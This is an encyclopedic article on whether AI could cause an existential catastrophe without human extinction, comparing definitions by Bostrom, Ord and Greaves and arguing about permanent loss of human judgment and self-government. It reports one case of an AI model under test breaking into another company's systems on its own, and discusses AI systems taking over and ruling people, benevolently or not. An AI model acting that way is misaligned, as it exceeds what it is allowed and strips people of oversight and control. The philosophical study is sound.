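# Existential risk from AI without extinction: the permanent loss of human judgment, knowledge of reality and self-government

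## What existential risk means, and how extinction came to stand for it

An existential risk is the possibility of an existential catastrophe, an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the most commonly cited examples. Philosophers have used the term in this sense since the early 2000s, and their definitions have always included some outcomes that people survive. In news reports and public appeals about AI, however, the term now usually means human extinction.

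Some writers argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, if people permanently lost the ability to make judgments, find out what is true, govern themselves and make sense of their lives. Whether such a loss would count as an existential catastrophe depends on how the term is defined.

### Bostrom's definitions of 2002 and 2013

The present sense of the term seems to go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car, for example, is a personal, endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. "Terminal" already covered more than death, since it included victims "irreversibly crippled" in their potential to live the life they aspire to, such as a person imprisoned for life or a people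 permanently enslaved. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

He then named four types. A bang is sudden extinction, by accident or by design. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", roughly a condition with capacities far beyond those of people today. One of his examples is a world government stable enough to stop progress for ever, and he cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as such a scenario. A shriek is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for instance because a small group controlled the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and chose its goals. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually changes until the things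 we value have disappeared or nearly so, perhaps because of evolutionary competition.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, rewrote both the definition and the list. An existential risk now threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The new classes are defined in relation to technological maturity, which he describes as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

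| Class (2013) | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A nuclear war that leaves no survivors |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable global regime blocks further technological change |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is very bad and beyond repair | Machines without consciousness replace biological minds, and nobody is left to enjoy the wealth |
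| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A hostile extraterrestrial civilisation destroys what humanity has built |

Bostrom's reason for putting the lower three rows in the same category as the first comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second prevents the rest of human history, which could last a billion years. Bostrom concluded that an existential catastrophe is especially bad mainly because of the future it destroys. If he is right, a catastrophe that kills no one can still be existential, because it can destroy that future. He judged all four classes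 to be comparably serious.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, so the end of *Homo sapiens* would not count as extinction if people had turned themselves into successors of another kind. His definition is narrower than "everybody dies" in that respect, but wider in that it includes catastrophes people survive. He also noted that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a view about what is valuable, so two people could agree on every fact about a future world and still disagree over whether it was a catastrophe.

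### Ord's version

The most widely read treatment, *The precipice* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), describes the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". It divides existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Lock-in means that a state of society has become extremely hard to change, whatever people later want.

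The research group Convergence Analysis, in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, set Ord's wording beside Bostrom's. Ord's core definition is short: an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, the set of futures that humanity could still bring about. He left the threshold vague on purpose, but he required that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. A lasting setback that cost humanity a third of its prospects would fall short. (Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt had discussed another approach in 2015, which uses expected value in place of potential.)

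Ord also argues that an existential catastrophe can happen before the suffering it causes. For slow disasters such as climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects. He allows for catastrophes that hurt nobody at first, and compares them to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child feels no immediate pain, but the decision may have settled the rest of its life. One of his examples of a dystopia that people might want is a world that never recognises some form of injustice. Convergence Analysis concluded more generally that humanity could lose its potential slowly, or without noticing.

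### From potential to extinction

Even so, the narrow reading became common early. Bostrom remarked in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction. Convergence Analysis later collected cases of writers who said "existential" when they meant "extinction", and advised them to say "extinction" instead. Specialists still distinguish the two. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, introduces existential risk as a related but distinct term.

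Bostrom's first paper may have contributed to this narrowing. Its subtitle refers to "human extinction scenarios and related hazards", and he discusses bangs first, as the most obvious kind. He also advises readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking, because he thought them much less probable, though he gave shrieks a substantial probability. Extinction also has a practical advantage in public argument, because nobody needs a theory of value to see what is wrong with it.

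That advantage was useful in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was deliberately short because, according to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people were already discussing a broad range of AI risks but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe.

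In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks, separate from the danger that future AI could threaten human existence. Disempowerment means the loss of effective influence over outcomes, whether or not formal authority remains. On Ord's scheme, it could also count as an existential risk, depending on how complete it was and whether people could ever undo it.

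Two and a half years later the emphasis had shifted somewhat. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. A short paragraph above the appeal lists the concerns, starting with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, followed by losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security risks, and finally "even potential human extinction".

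The difference from 2023 is real but limited. Disempowerment now heads the list of harms, but that list is in the preamble, and the appeal itself names no particular harm. A reader also cannot tell from the paragraph whether its drafters had in mind a long but recoverable setback or a permanent one. The word "even" still marks extinction as the most extreme harm.

In September 2026 the debate returned almost entirely to extinction. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems do what their makers intend (alignment science), replied that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could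 kill all humans"*). He added that current models pose a low risk and that he worries about superintelligence (IBTimes Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

Sceptics also argued about extinction. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, quoted Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought such an outcome "very far away" and would worry more about an escaped virus. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry had imposed. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was far more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others than of AI acting on its own. He also wrote of "the extinction risk (or 'x risk')", as though extinction risk and existential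 risk were the same. He cited a poll of about 2,300 responses in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, but noted that critics had accused the pollster of asking leading questions in its work on AI.

The narrow reading also affects how people report risk estimates. *He who fights monsters... and AI*, in the magazine New Humanist, explains "p(doom)", a slang term among AI researchers, as the probability that superintelligence wipes us out. It illustrates this with a 2023 survey whose median answer was 5%, but it says the survey asked experts about extinction *or* permanent disempowerment. Broad and Metz ask how likely scientists consider a pandemic that would wipe out most human life, and answer with Ord's estimate of one in 30 over a century. Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which he defines to include a collapse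 or a dystopia that people live through. Both present an estimate for the broad category as an estimate of mass death, and nobody can tell from it how much probability the experts gave to outcomes with survivors.

### What the broader proposal adds

During the September dispute Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that developers believe AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The parenthesis caught the attention of the researcher Sebastian Benthall. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what outcomes could possibly be similarly bad. He used a standard formula from risk analysis,

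R = H × E × V,

where R is the risk, H the probability of a hazard, E the exposure (the value of whatever is in danger) and V the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. In an extinction scenario the exposure is all human life from some date onwards. When Hinton warns instead that AI might dominate humanity, and advises anyone curious about life below the "apex intelligence" to ask a chicken, the exposure is a different one. The evidence has to change with it. Benthall, who finds much of the alarm irrational and regards humanity as resilient, thinks the question of domination belongs to social science and the history of how some people have dominated others, more than to those who test language models.

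A capacity-based definition gives one answer to the question of what is exposed. On such a definition, the permanent loss of certain human capacities is itself an existential catastrophe, whatever happens to the population. The proposal examined here has four capacities in view:

- Judgment is the ability to frame a problem, weigh evidence and reasons, reach a conclusion and answer for it.
- Reality-tracking is a society's ability to form accurate beliefs about the world and to find and correct its errors.
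- Self-government is the ability of people together to set, contest and reverse the decisions that shape their common life.
- The making of meaning is the ability of people to work out for themselves what their lives and common undertakings are for.

Part of this list has a precedent in Bostrom's 2013 paper. He argued that because our understanding of value may be confused, we should preserve and if possible improve "our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly". He wanted humanity to reach a state with sounder judgment, more knowledge, better global coordination, more powerful technology and uncorrupted values. Sounder judgment, more knowledge and better coordination overlap with judgment, reality-tracking and self-government, and uncorrupted values come near to meaning. But in that paper Bostrom valued these things chiefly as means to a good future, so losing them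 is dangerous because of what humanity would then fail to achieve. The capacity-based view treats the loss itself as the catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) comes close to this position when it counts the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

The AI systems of late 2026 are mostly large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text. People use them to draft letters and reports, write software, summarise evidence and recommend what to do. Companies also run them as agents, giving the program a goal and a set of tools and letting it work through a long series of steps with little or no supervision. The results can surprise the people in charge. In July 2026, CBS News reported, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. In ordinary office work, an employee who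 used to study a case and decide it may now read a recommendation and approve it. Approving it is formal participation, meaning that the employee has a recognised role in the decision. It becomes substantive participation only if the employee shapes the outcome. Someone who approves recommendations for long enough may also lose the skill of deciding, or never acquire it, which is called deskilling.

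## How the main definitions classify a world where people survive but no longer decide

Suppose the habit of approving a machine's recommendations spreads from the office to every institution. People live long, healthy and comfortable lives, but AI systems write the laws, run the economy and choose which research to fund, and no vote, strike or court ruling can ever change this. Whether this world has suffered an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on the definition.

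In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023, published in *The Monist* in 2024), Hilary Greaves sorts the available definitions into four approaches, based on extinction, value as things actually turn out, expected value, and potential.

### Extinction

The simplest definition in Greaves's survey equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. She amends this to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so she counts only premature extinction. She also broadens the definition beyond humans because, much as in Bostrom's 2013 paper, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not count as a catastrophe if suitable successors take its place.

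Under either version, the world described above has suffered no catastrophe, since everyone in it is alive. Greaves rejects the approach because it excludes outcomes that worry analysts at least as much, such as a totalitarian regime taking permanent control of the world.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) made a similar point with a story. A regime controls the Earth through mass surveillance for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime became impossible to escape. They still liked the extinction-only definition for its clarity.

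Their regime is oppressive, but the AI rulers in this example keep people comfortable. Whether this handover of power was also a catastrophe depends on what people lost by it.

### Value as things turn out

Under a second definition in the survey, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value relative to a world in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly, so that extinction is a 100% loss. Most of her examples concern well-being, but she allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of some other kind of value could also count.

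Applying this definition to the AI-run world requires knowing the rest of its history. Humanity may have lost little if the systems look after people well for a million years, but nearly everything if they stop after a century. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, makes the same observation about a human dictator in charge of a permanently stable world regime: the value of the resulting society could be anywhere from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. The article also counts it as an existential catastrophe if an AI takes power, creates a future of almost no value and preserves human beings much as people have preserved giant pandas.

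Nobody could be certain on the day of the takeover whether it was a catastrophe in this sense. Greaves does not think this defeats the definition, because people can still estimate the probability of a catastrophe and try to reduce it. She finds it stranger that helping someone across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through a long chain of accidents, to a worldwide dictatorship a hundred years later. Requiring a reasonably predictable chain of causes would rule this out, but that requirement already relies on what people could have foreseen. Greaves suggests that it may be more natural to define the catastrophe by expected value.

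### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large part of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities. They reached this definition by considering a totalitarian regime that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition does not clearly classify this case, because it requires a permanent and drastic destruction of potential. If humanity later escaped, the loss would turn out not to have been permanent. Yet it would be wrong to deny that entering the regime is an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any other.

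Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that potential comes in degrees. On their definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe when it enters a regime it is unlikely to escape, because it loses most of its expected value. If the hope of escape later disappears, humanity loses most of the value that remained, which is a second existential catastrophe. If humanity does escape, its expected value rises greatly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

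Greaves writes the condition more exactly. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V after C) > α × [E(V) − E(V after extinction)],

where E(V) is the expected value of the future and α is whatever counts as a "large fraction". She suggests that 90% would be a reasonable figure for α, and so would 50%.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the future has an expected value of 60 before the handover to AI, on a scale where immediate extinction is 0. If the AI rulers are indifferent to human good and keep people comfortable only as a by-product of other aims, the value falls to 12. If they are benevolent, it falls only to 55.

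| Illustrative figures | Indifferent AI rulers | Benevolent AI rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value before the handover | 60 | 60 |
| Expected value after it | 12 | 55 |
| Share of value lost | 80% | about 8% |
| Catastrophe if α is 50%? | Yes | No |
| Catastrophe if α is 90%? | No | No |

People have no say in either world. If losing 50% of the value is enough to count as a catastrophe, the loss of control is a catastrophe under indifferent rulers but not under benevolent ones. If the threshold is 90%, it is not a catastrophe under either, even though four-fifths of the value is lost under indifferent rulers.

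In practice, nobody would know beforehand whether the rulers would be benevolent. If p is the probability that they are, the expected value after the handover is 12 + 43p. With α at 50%, the handover is a catastrophe if that value is below 30, which happens when p is below about 42%. Better evidence that AI systems are benevolent could therefore raise p enough that the handover no longer counts as a catastrophe, even though people would not regain any of their decisions.

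The benevolent case can still matter a great deal by this measure, because a certain loss of 5 points out of 60 is as bad, in expectation, as an 8% chance of immediate extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who try only to prevent existential catastrophes will neglect smaller lasting losses like this one. In its example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation 5% less valuable from then on. Someone who only minimised existential risk would choose this government, even though the world would be better off without it.

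The figure of 55 also depends on unstated assumptions about how large the future might have been. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one participant said that writers on existential risk usually want to count a future that has stopped progressing as an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people live good lives in it. Someone who expected humanity to settle the galaxy would put the loss under kind but unambitious rulers much higher than 5.

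In the indifferent case, the lives of the AI systems would also count towards the total on Greaves's broad reading of "humanity", if the systems were conscious and flourishing. The 12 could then rise to 55 or more, even though the rulers remained just as indifferent to people. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) gives an extreme example, in which digital minds copied from a religious extremist kill every human being, then spread through the cosmos and live happily from then on. Torres argued that this would not be an existential catastrophe under a definition based only on the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life.

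Under a value definition, people's loss of control matters through its effects. It may lower total value by leaving them with worse lives or with no way to correct a bad policy. If the rulers prevent these harms, the loss of control barely lowers the total. Under a capacity-based definition, the permanent loss of self-government is itself the catastrophe, so the classification is the same in both columns of the table.

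A defender of the value approach can respond by counting self-government as part of the value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. Someone who thought that 40 of the original 60 points came from people running their own affairs would not accept 55 as the figure for benevolent rule. Without some very large compensating benefit, the figure would be about 20, a loss of two-thirds, and at a threshold of 50% the benevolent takeover would be a catastrophe. This narrows the gap between the two approaches considerably. They still differ over compensation, because a large enough gain in health or pleasure can offset any number of points lost from self-government under the value approach, but not under a capacity-based definition.

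Greaves also considers whose probabilities to use, which matters here because comfortable people may not notice that they have lost control. In a case she calls *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it, but advanced AI has made the regime permanent and only its inner circle knows. If the public later learned the truth, its estimate of the future's value would collapse. Simply updating the probabilities on the news (conditioning) would make the discovery count as the catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that the discovery was evidence of it. She therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, an operation from decision theory that includes only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal.

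On Greaves's preferred definition, a handover of power can be an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if nobody notices for generations. People born long afterwards pose a related difficulty. They have always known that machines decide, so their estimate of how good the future will be already reflects this and does not fall. Greaves answers that one should judge the event by the probabilities that held before it occurred.

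### Potential, and futures that nobody can choose

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. Convergence Analysis noted that Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines the amount of potential. Greaves tries several ways of answering this question.

Potential might mean the value of the best future that remains possible. Ord similarly describes humanity's potential as "the upper bound to what we might be able to achieve", whether one measures achievement in well-being, knowledge, art or justice (Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*). Greaves objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom, so on this reading potential might never fall.

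Her more realistic counterexample is a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity dies out. The best possible future could still happen, so potential in this sense has hardly changed, yet the concept should plainly cover such a takeover. In the illustrative figures, a 1% chance of returning from 12 to 60 raises the expected value only to 12.48.

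Dismissing a 1% chance as too remote to be a "live" possibility already relies on its probability. A sensible measure of potential therefore has to account for how likely each future is as well as how good it is, which expected value already does. For this reason, Greaves holds that definitions by potential and by expected value coincide once potential is properly understood, though she says her argument is not watertight.

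On another reading, which Ord has considered, humanity's potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading because many catastrophes consist in humanity failing to follow that course. For example, a dictatorship that would otherwise be permanent would soon end if everyone, including the dictator, behaved as well as possible, so the assumption rules out the scenario being assessed.

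This objection has less force when the rulers are AIs. If they are not counted as part of humanity, people could behave flawlessly from now on and still change nothing. On the best-conduct reading, humanity's potential has then shrunk to whatever the machines provide. This is true even under benevolent rulers, because people can no longer reach any of the futures better than 55 that they might have chosen for themselves. The best-conduct reading, though rejected, therefore comes closer to the capacity-based view than expected value does.

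Whether a future still counts as open when it is physically possible but no one can choose it depends on what the word "open" is used for. Physical possibility and probability are enough for a forecast of how well things will go, but not for a judgment about what people are able to do. Imagine two versions of the AI-run world, each with a 1% chance of a return to human control. In one, a political movement might persuade or outmanoeuvre the systems. In the other, a hardware fault might disable them. If the outcomes are equally good, the expected value is the same. But only the people in the first world can do anything about their situation, and it would be odd to say that those in the second still govern themselves a little because a fault might occur.

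A participant in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* reported that the researcher Daniel Dewey had suggested defining existential risk without reference to value, as a reduction in the number of options available. The participant thought the idea was doomed. They argued that anyone who tried to count options objectively would end up counting particles, their possible arrangements or the available energy, and that nobody cares about those for their own sake.

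In the AI-run world, for example, the rulers may be able to build things that people never could, so a count of physically possible futures might well go up after the handover. The proposal looks better if an option has to be something that a particular agent can choose. People in that world might keep thousands of private options, such as where to live and whom to marry, but have no collective ones. The distinction between private and collective options captures the loss quite well, even if the rulers are benevolent.

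Counting options is still a poor measure, because a thousand near-identical bad futures would add a thousand options and a treaty that made nuclear war impossible would remove one. Some options matter more than others, and deciding which ones requires a value judgment. That judgment need not be about how good each outcome would be, since someone could hold that the power to change the government matters whether or not people would use it well.

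### The charge of hidden moral assumptions

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that evaluations of this kind have shaped the whole field without enough scrutiny. They attribute the field's standard definitions to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that it would be valuable for people to turn into enhanced successors (transhumanism), that one should maximise total well-being (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the far future usually matter most (strong longtermism). They consider this combination rare among the world's population. They point out that, by Bostrom's standard, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe.

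Definitions based on "potential" or "expected value" look more neutral because they do not state what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp think this can make matters worse, because in practice writers assume that space settlement and posthuman life are valuable, and readers find it harder to challenge values that an author has not declared. They also argue that Ord's programme is circular. He wants humanity to become safe from existential risk first and work out what its potential is afterwards, in a "Long Reflection", but people cannot tell whether their potential is safe until they know what it is. Torres had earlier observed that no fact settles disputes about humanity's potential. An anarcho-primitivist, for instance, might think that humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering.

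Someone who cares chiefly about pleasant experience may well rate a world under benevolent rule at 55, while someone who cares about freedom and civic virtue may rate it at 12. The two could agree on every fact about the AI systems and the people living under them.

Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethical questions of how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are good. They concede that almost nobody wants certain futures, such as a nuclear winter. They also suggest that starting with dystopias that most theories of value reject would be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

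The best reply is that Greaves's formula lets people supply their own account of value. A critic who prizes equality or freedom can use it as well as a utilitarian can, and will get a different list of catastrophes. Greaves also doubts that a purely descriptive definition would better help people with different values discuss the subject. Either they will agree on which events are existential catastrophes but not on how bad those are, or they will agree on how bad existential catastrophes are but not on which events qualify, and she sees no clear advantage in either. Even extinction is not a fully neutral criterion, since Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what people take "humanity" to mean depends on what they value about human beings, and that this affects whether and how they ought to prevent its extinction.

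This answers the charge that the expected-value definition is inherently utilitarian. It does not answer the complaints about who fills in the blank and about a threshold too vague for a risk assessment that others could repeat. Greaves thinks α should be vague, because the concept is vague in the same way. But a fall from 60 to 12 counts at one of her two figures and not at the other, which is a serious drawback for anyone who must decide whether a given system poses an existential risk.

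A capacity-based definition may avoid only part of the dispute. One can investigate whether people are able to contest and reverse decisions without first agreeing on the good life. Greaves describes a general method of this sort, replacing evaluative words with a description that one believes picks out the important cases. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) partly follow this approach. They describe a future by biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency, and list permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, possible even in a prosperous world. But they also say that the loss of agency must be extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's potential, and that judging this involves deciding which forms of influence matter.

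Their wording leaves unclear whether a world ruled by benevolent machines counts as a catastrophe. If the loss of agency matters only as a sign that value has been destroyed, that world does not count, because people have lost their agency but the value remains. To count it as a catastrophe, one has to show that people lose something of great importance when they can no longer decide, however well the machines decide for them.

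## The argument that losing human capacities can itself be an existential catastrophe

The case for saying that people who live comfortably under benevolent machines have suffered an existential catastrophe has five steps:

1. What is worth preserving in humanity includes its standing as the author of its own future.
2. That standing consists in certain capacities: judgment, reality-tracking, self-government and the making of meaning.
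3. People can lose these capacities while they stay alive.
4. AI could cause their loss across the whole of humanity and for good.
5. Such a loss would therefore be an existential catastrophe.

The first four steps do not establish the fifth. Someone could agree that authorship of the future is worth preserving and still think that health, friendship, knowledge and pleasure together matter more. On that view, a humanity that lost its authorship but kept these would have kept most of what mattered. The argument therefore also needs the claim that losing authorship for good is comparable to losing most of what the future could have been.

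Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, defended a version of the argument for the general public in a 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*. He argued that AI will gradually weaken abilities that people consider essential to being human, though it will not end the world. Krook (2025) defends another version in *When Autonomy Breaks*, warning of a "slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy", which he expects even if AI always acts in humanity's best interests.

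The most sweeping version of this argument is a long essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 by KunYuan, the founder of TRANTOR LABS, a small AI company in Singapore. It describes "subjecthood death", an end state in which people survive and institutions run smoothly, but humanity no longer directs its own future. KunYuan has a stake in this diagnosis, because the essay presents the company's planned AI architecture as part of the remedy.

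### Whether authorship is worth preserving

In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord says he centres his definition on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. If humanity fails, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or what is just disappears too. But on this reasoning, the capacity matters for what it achieves. If a benevolent AI pushed the world towards the good more reliably than people do, Ord's reason would give no grounds to regret handing over to it. Thought experiments can help show whether human authorship of the future also matters apart from its results.

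In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reasons not to plug in for life. He argued that people want to actually do certain things, not just experience doing them, and that they want to be a certain kind of person and to be in contact with a reality that no one has manufactured. If he is right, more matters in a life than how it feels from the inside.

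Several of Nozick's reasons for rejecting the experience machine do not apply to people under benevolent AI rule, because their friends and their novels are real. His less famous "result machine", from the same discussion, is a closer comparison. It would bring about in the world whatever result its user would have brought about, so the results would be real but the user would not have produced them. Nozick thought that people would still find something lacking, because such machines would be living their lives for them. A world that owes all its laws, discoveries and institutions to benevolent AI resembles a result machine for the whole species.

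But reluctance to enter the experience machine is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who refuse may just prefer the life they know. After twenty years inside, they might refuse to leave for the same reason. People born under AI rule would have known no other life and might well be content, but neither their contentment nor our reluctance would prove whether they had lost anything.

A human zoo whose residents know where they are tests the premise without any illusion. Krook quotes a remark, which *Life* magazine attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970, that once computers were in control they might, if we were lucky, "decide to keep us as pets". Suppose they do, and treat us very well. The enclosure is the size of a continent, the residents marry, work and quarrel as they please, and the keepers cure every disease. The residents lack only a say over the keepers, who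 could close a town or ban a book at any time but have never done so.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that such people would be unfree. He draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, especially Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

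Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly superintelligence "might not be so bad". The comparison with God suggests a difficulty for Sparrow, because many religious believers think they live under a being who could overrule any human choice and do not regard this as a misfortune.

If the zoo's residents could vote to make the keepers leave but never did, their daily lives would be exactly the same, yet most people would probably consider their position much better. Since the vote adds only authorship, the comparison supports the first premise. It does not show how much authorship is worth. Many who prefer the zoo with a vote would hesitate if having it meant the return of smallpox.

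Krook makes a far stronger claim, that the loss of autonomy is a harm for which "no reward can adequately compensate". To support it, he considers the claim made in the 1850s by defenders of American slavery, such as George Fitzhugh, that enslaved people were happy. Krook responds by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. He concludes that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy.

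This history discredits the slaveholders' testimony, but it does not test Krook's claim that no reward could make up for lost autonomy. Enslaved people suffered terribly, and their suffering alone is enough to condemn what was done to them. To prove his claim, Krook would have to grant that someone's happiness was real and then explain why losing autonomy in exchange for it was still unacceptable.

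He also compares AI rule to a conservatorship, in which a court transfers control of a person's money, property and life choices to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under her father's conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, and told the judge that she wanted her life back. Krook imagines AI placing all of humanity under such an arrangement for our own good. But Spears knew she had lost control and hated it, and her guardian had no superhuman wisdom. Her case shows how bad it is when someone runs another person's life against their will, but it is weaker evidence about people who never miss the control.

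### Which capacities count, and whose they are

Krook defines autonomy as a person's capacity to direct their own life, from their own motives and without outside control. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he emphasises second-order desires, or desires about what to want, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Autonomy belongs to individuals, but people can author humanity's future only together, and either is possible without the other. The residents of the zoo choose their spouses and trades freely but have no influence on where their civilisation is going. Conversely, many citizens of a healthy democracy may let a party or a parent make up their minds for them.

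A capacity also combines a skill with the power to use it. A judge dismissed by a dictator still knows how to weigh evidence, but can no longer rule on cases. After thirty years of signing machine-written rulings, a judge may have lost the skill while keeping the office. Humanity's authorship depends on both skill and power. Practice can restore a skill, but people regain lost power only if whoever holds it gives it up or loses it.

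KunYuan is mainly worried about the judge who stays in office but participates only formally. The essay counts a signature, a vote or a click on "confirm" as formal participation. It says substantive participation also requires people to understand the process, form a judgment, take responsibility and have a real influence on the direction institutions take.

KunYuan distinguishes judging from making the final choice. Someone who only makes the final choice picks from existing options, after someone or something else has framed the problem and sifted the evidence.

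According to the essay, AI can weaken substantive participation in two ways. In "substitutive deprivation", AI replaces people in their roles. In "mediated restructuring", people keep their roles, but AI prepares the problem, the evidence, the options and the reasons before they start. In one of KunYuan's examples, an AI system finds the precedents for a case, ranks the relevant statutes, drafts the opinion and marks the points that might lead to an appeal. The judge revises the wording and issues the ruling. The court's records show that a human judge decided the case, but the judge may never learn which precedents the system left out. In another example, a researcher picks a topic from an AI-written review of the field and never sees the directions it omitted.

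However, judges have long relied on clerks, and ministers choose among options that their officials drew up. If substantive participation meant doing all the framing and sifting in person, hardly any senior official would ever have participated substantively. A defender of the distinction can answer that clerks are human, so a person has still done the judging and can be asked to explain it, whereas there may be no such person when a judge relies on an AI system. The distinction is therefore more convincing for humanity as a whole, which is what the argument about existential risk concerns, than for any single official.

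But if capacities are what matters, human beings may not need to be the ones who have them. Ord writes that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them. AI systems that judged well, discovered the truth and governed themselves might then count as a thriving humanity, even if human beings had lost these capacities or died out.

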